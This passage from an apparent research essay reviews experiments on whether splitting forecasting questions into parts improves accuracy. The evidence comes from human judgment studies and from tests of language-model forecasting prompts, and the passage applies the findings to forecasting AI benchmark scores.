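People also give too little weight to causes that a list omits. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was responsible. People who saw the full diagram attributed 39.0% of failures to the starting system, the ignition and vandalism combined, and 7.8% to "all other problems". A second group saw a diagram without those three branches. To be consistent with the first group, they should have attributed 46.8% of failures to other problems, but they attributed only 14.0%. Most of the 39.0% went instead to the causes still on the diagram. The battery's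 share, for example, rose from 26.4% to 43.2%.

| Cause of the failure | Full diagram | Shortened diagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% |
| Starting system, ignition and vandalism | 39.0% | not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% |

Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. The 46.8% comes from the first group's guesses, not measured failures, so a forecaster can't use it to decide how much to increase the entry for unlisted causes. The experiment does show that people don't reliably make that entry larger when a list is less complete.

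A benchmark forecast may be too high if it neglects obstacles, or too low if it neglects sources of improvement, as with Steinhardt's MMLU list. Forcing the gains to add up to the missing points doesn't solve this, because people in the car experiment neglected causes even though they divided up 100% of the failures.

### Multiplying probabilities and thinking for longer

These experiments only weakly support forecasts such as the one for transformative AGI, which multiplies the probabilities of ten conditions, because they deal mainly with effects on a time series or factors in a physical quantity. Experiments need to test whether people who estimate conditional probabilities and multiply them forecast more accurately than people who judge the final event directly.

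Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, come closer, because they asked about real yes-or-no events. In April 2019, 96 people forecast whether three things would happen in the next 30 days: Theresa May calling an election, Coca-Cola's chief executive announcing a cannabis-based drink, and Rafael Nadal playing in a hard-court tournament. For each event, they answered four questions in order:

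1. How likely is this person to act?
2. What chance of success would the person need in order to act?
3. What chance of success does the person actually have?
4. How likely is this person to act? (The first question again.)

Gomez and colleagues combined the second and third answers using four formulas, which can give very different forecasts from the same two answers. Suppose a participant thinks May would want a 60% chance of winning before acting but has a 40% chance. Under the simplest formula, May acts only if her actual chance exceeds the required one, so the forecast is 0%. Another formula divides the actual chance by the sum of the two chances and gives 40%. A third, the logit formula, gives 45%.

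The researchers compared the results by Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

The simplest formula did worse than people's direct forecasts, and the other three did better. But about half of the recombined forecasts still scored worse than 0.25. Some of the improvement probably came from preventing confident mistakes, since the logit formula can't give a probability below 27% or above 73%. That would also explain why recombining helped the worst forecasters and hurt the best ones. With only three events, a formula could have done well by luck.

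The fourth question helps address a common objection, that splitting a problem works only because it makes people think about it for longer. After considering the parts, people changed about 31% of their answers, and the changed forecasts improved by 0.05 on average, or about 0.015 when averaged over all the answers. These were still direct forecasts, so thinking about the parts seems to help some people even without a formula. But Gomez and colleagues had no comparison group that simply answered the first question twice, so the improvement might have come from a second try.

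Time may also have affected the experiment on unknown quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong gave the people who estimated parts half as many problems, because splitting takes longer, so that group presumably had about twice as long for each one. Extra time can't explain the whole pattern, though, because the same group did much worse on the problem about Argentine immigrants. A fair test would give both groups equal time and let the direct forecasters use it as they liked. The direct forecasters might do better, since working through a fixed set of parts can take time away from considerations that a forecaster would have found more useful.

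### Language models that split questions

Language models make such comparisons easier, because researchers can ask a model the same question with and without an instruction to split it into parts. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 additions to a plain request for a probability, using 100 questions about events in December 2024 and four models from that year, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows the average change in Brier score for the prompts most relevant here. Negative numbers are improvements.

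| Prompt | Change in Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Event decomposition | +0.007 |
| Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from parts) | +0.008 |
| Time decomposition | −0.008 |
| Reasoning step by step | −0.011 |

None of these changes was statistically significant. The standard error for event decomposition was about 0.006, so its true effect probably lies between an improvement of 0.004 and a loss of 0.018, which makes a large benefit unlikely for these models. Step-by-step reasoning is a rough comparison for the objection about thinking longer, because it makes a model write more without telling it to divide the event. It did slightly better than event decomposition. Two other structured prompts clearly made forecasts worse, each raising the Brier score by at least 0.03. One asked for Bayesian reasoning, which updates an initial probability as evidence comes in, and the other told the model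 to propose, evaluate and select a forecast.

Decomposition did better in a later test by FutureSearch. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, drew 500 questions at random from a larger set about events in late 2025. An AI agent wrote three to five subquestions for each, and GPT-5 researched and forecast them. Gemini 3 Pro then answered the original question, either with or without this material. The subquestions improved its Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. When the researchers resampled the questions 10,000 times, the version with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of the samples.

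The result is promising, but the two versions didn't have equal information. The subquestions came with extra research, which GPT-5 carried out two days after the main research. A fair comparison would put the same effort and time into more research on the original question. Gemini combined the subquestion answers using its own judgement, so the experiment doesn't test multiplying or adding them.

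Two components of the Brier score suggest where the improvement came from. Calibration error is low when events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Refinement is high when a forecaster gives different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. With the subquestions, calibration error fell from 0.026 to 0.008, which more than accounts for the improvement, while refinement got slightly worse, falling from 0.091 to 0.083.

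Bosse and colleagues also found that the models they tested gave average probabilities of 37% to 42%, while only 29% of the events happened. Many questions were about whether an institution would do something it had announced, which almost never happened within three months. If the subquestions helped by drawing attention to the remaining steps, they may have corrected a general bias towards "yes". The same correction could make forecasts of AI benchmark scores worse, because forecasters have often underestimated them. For instance, Hypermind's forecasters were 38 points too low on MATH in 2022.

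Wen and Gui's *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks* describes a different kind of splitting. Their system, WorldFork, turns a description of an event into several possible timelines, tracks the people or organizations involved, and derives a forecast from the probability assigned to each timeline. On 24 events that had already happened, requiring it to always branch cut the Brier score from 0.282 to 0.214. Averaging WorldFork's forecast with a direct one lowered the score to 0.205.

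The original 0.282 is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, so the branching started from a poor forecast. The comparison is also between two versions of WorldFork. The direct forecast must have scored at least 0.196, because the average of two forecasts can't score worse than the average of their scores, so it could have been better or worse than WorldFork's 0.214. Wen and Gui hid identifying details in the event descriptions, but acknowledge that this only partly prevents a model from remembering what happened. They present the numbers as descriptive, which seems right, since their test of the improvement gave p = 0.064, the bootstrap interval included zero, and they had tried several comparisons.

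Other systems include splitting as part of a larger design. In *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), an agent called Branchus has a scheduler that divides a question and sends the parts to helper agents. One searches for evidence and another judges its quality. Testing whether splitting improves such a system's forecasts would require also running it without the scheduler.

### Applying the results to AI benchmarks

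In most of the experiments on people, the researchers supplied the parts. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, pointed out this limitation and trained people to create their own breakdowns. Benchmark forecasters also have to create their own, and a poor choice of bottlenecks can cause errors that don't arise when an experimenter supplies a correct formula. Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson's participants also knew which events had disturbed the series, whereas nobody has a complete list of what will change an AI benchmark score over the next year.

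Forecasters also have to choose how many parts to use. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) examines how the number of events affects a forecast's precision when a forecaster estimates the average outcome under each of several possible events, then weights those averages by the events' probabilities. This method is very close to the exact formula for expected gain. A finer split can use more specific knowledge, but each new event needs two more estimates. Splitting "better perception" into charts, photographs and video is worthwhile if the forecaster has separate evidence for each, such as failure counts or repair experiments. Without that evidence, the split mostly adds guesses and risks an unpacking effect.

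The experiments therefore support separate estimates most strongly where the parts have distinct effects and people have data on each. They give much weaker support for multiplying judged probabilities, and they don't establish that listing bottlenecks predicts benchmark scores better than a trend line does.

Judging by the variation in FutureSearch's results, testing that directly would take roughly 1,500 questions for an 80% chance of clearly detecting an improvement of 0.009 in the Brier score. An experiment with 70 questions could reliably detect only an improvement of about 0.04 or more. It would be hard to get 1,500 independent outcomes from AI benchmarks, because one new model can raise the scores on dozens of them at once.

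Forecasters can get more evidence from each benchmark by scoring their estimates for each bottleneck as well as the total forecast. Each probability that a bottleneck will be solved can get its own Brier score once the forecast date arrives, if the forecaster defined "solved" in advance. The estimated gains from solving each bottleneck are harder to score because someone has to run repair experiments to separate them.
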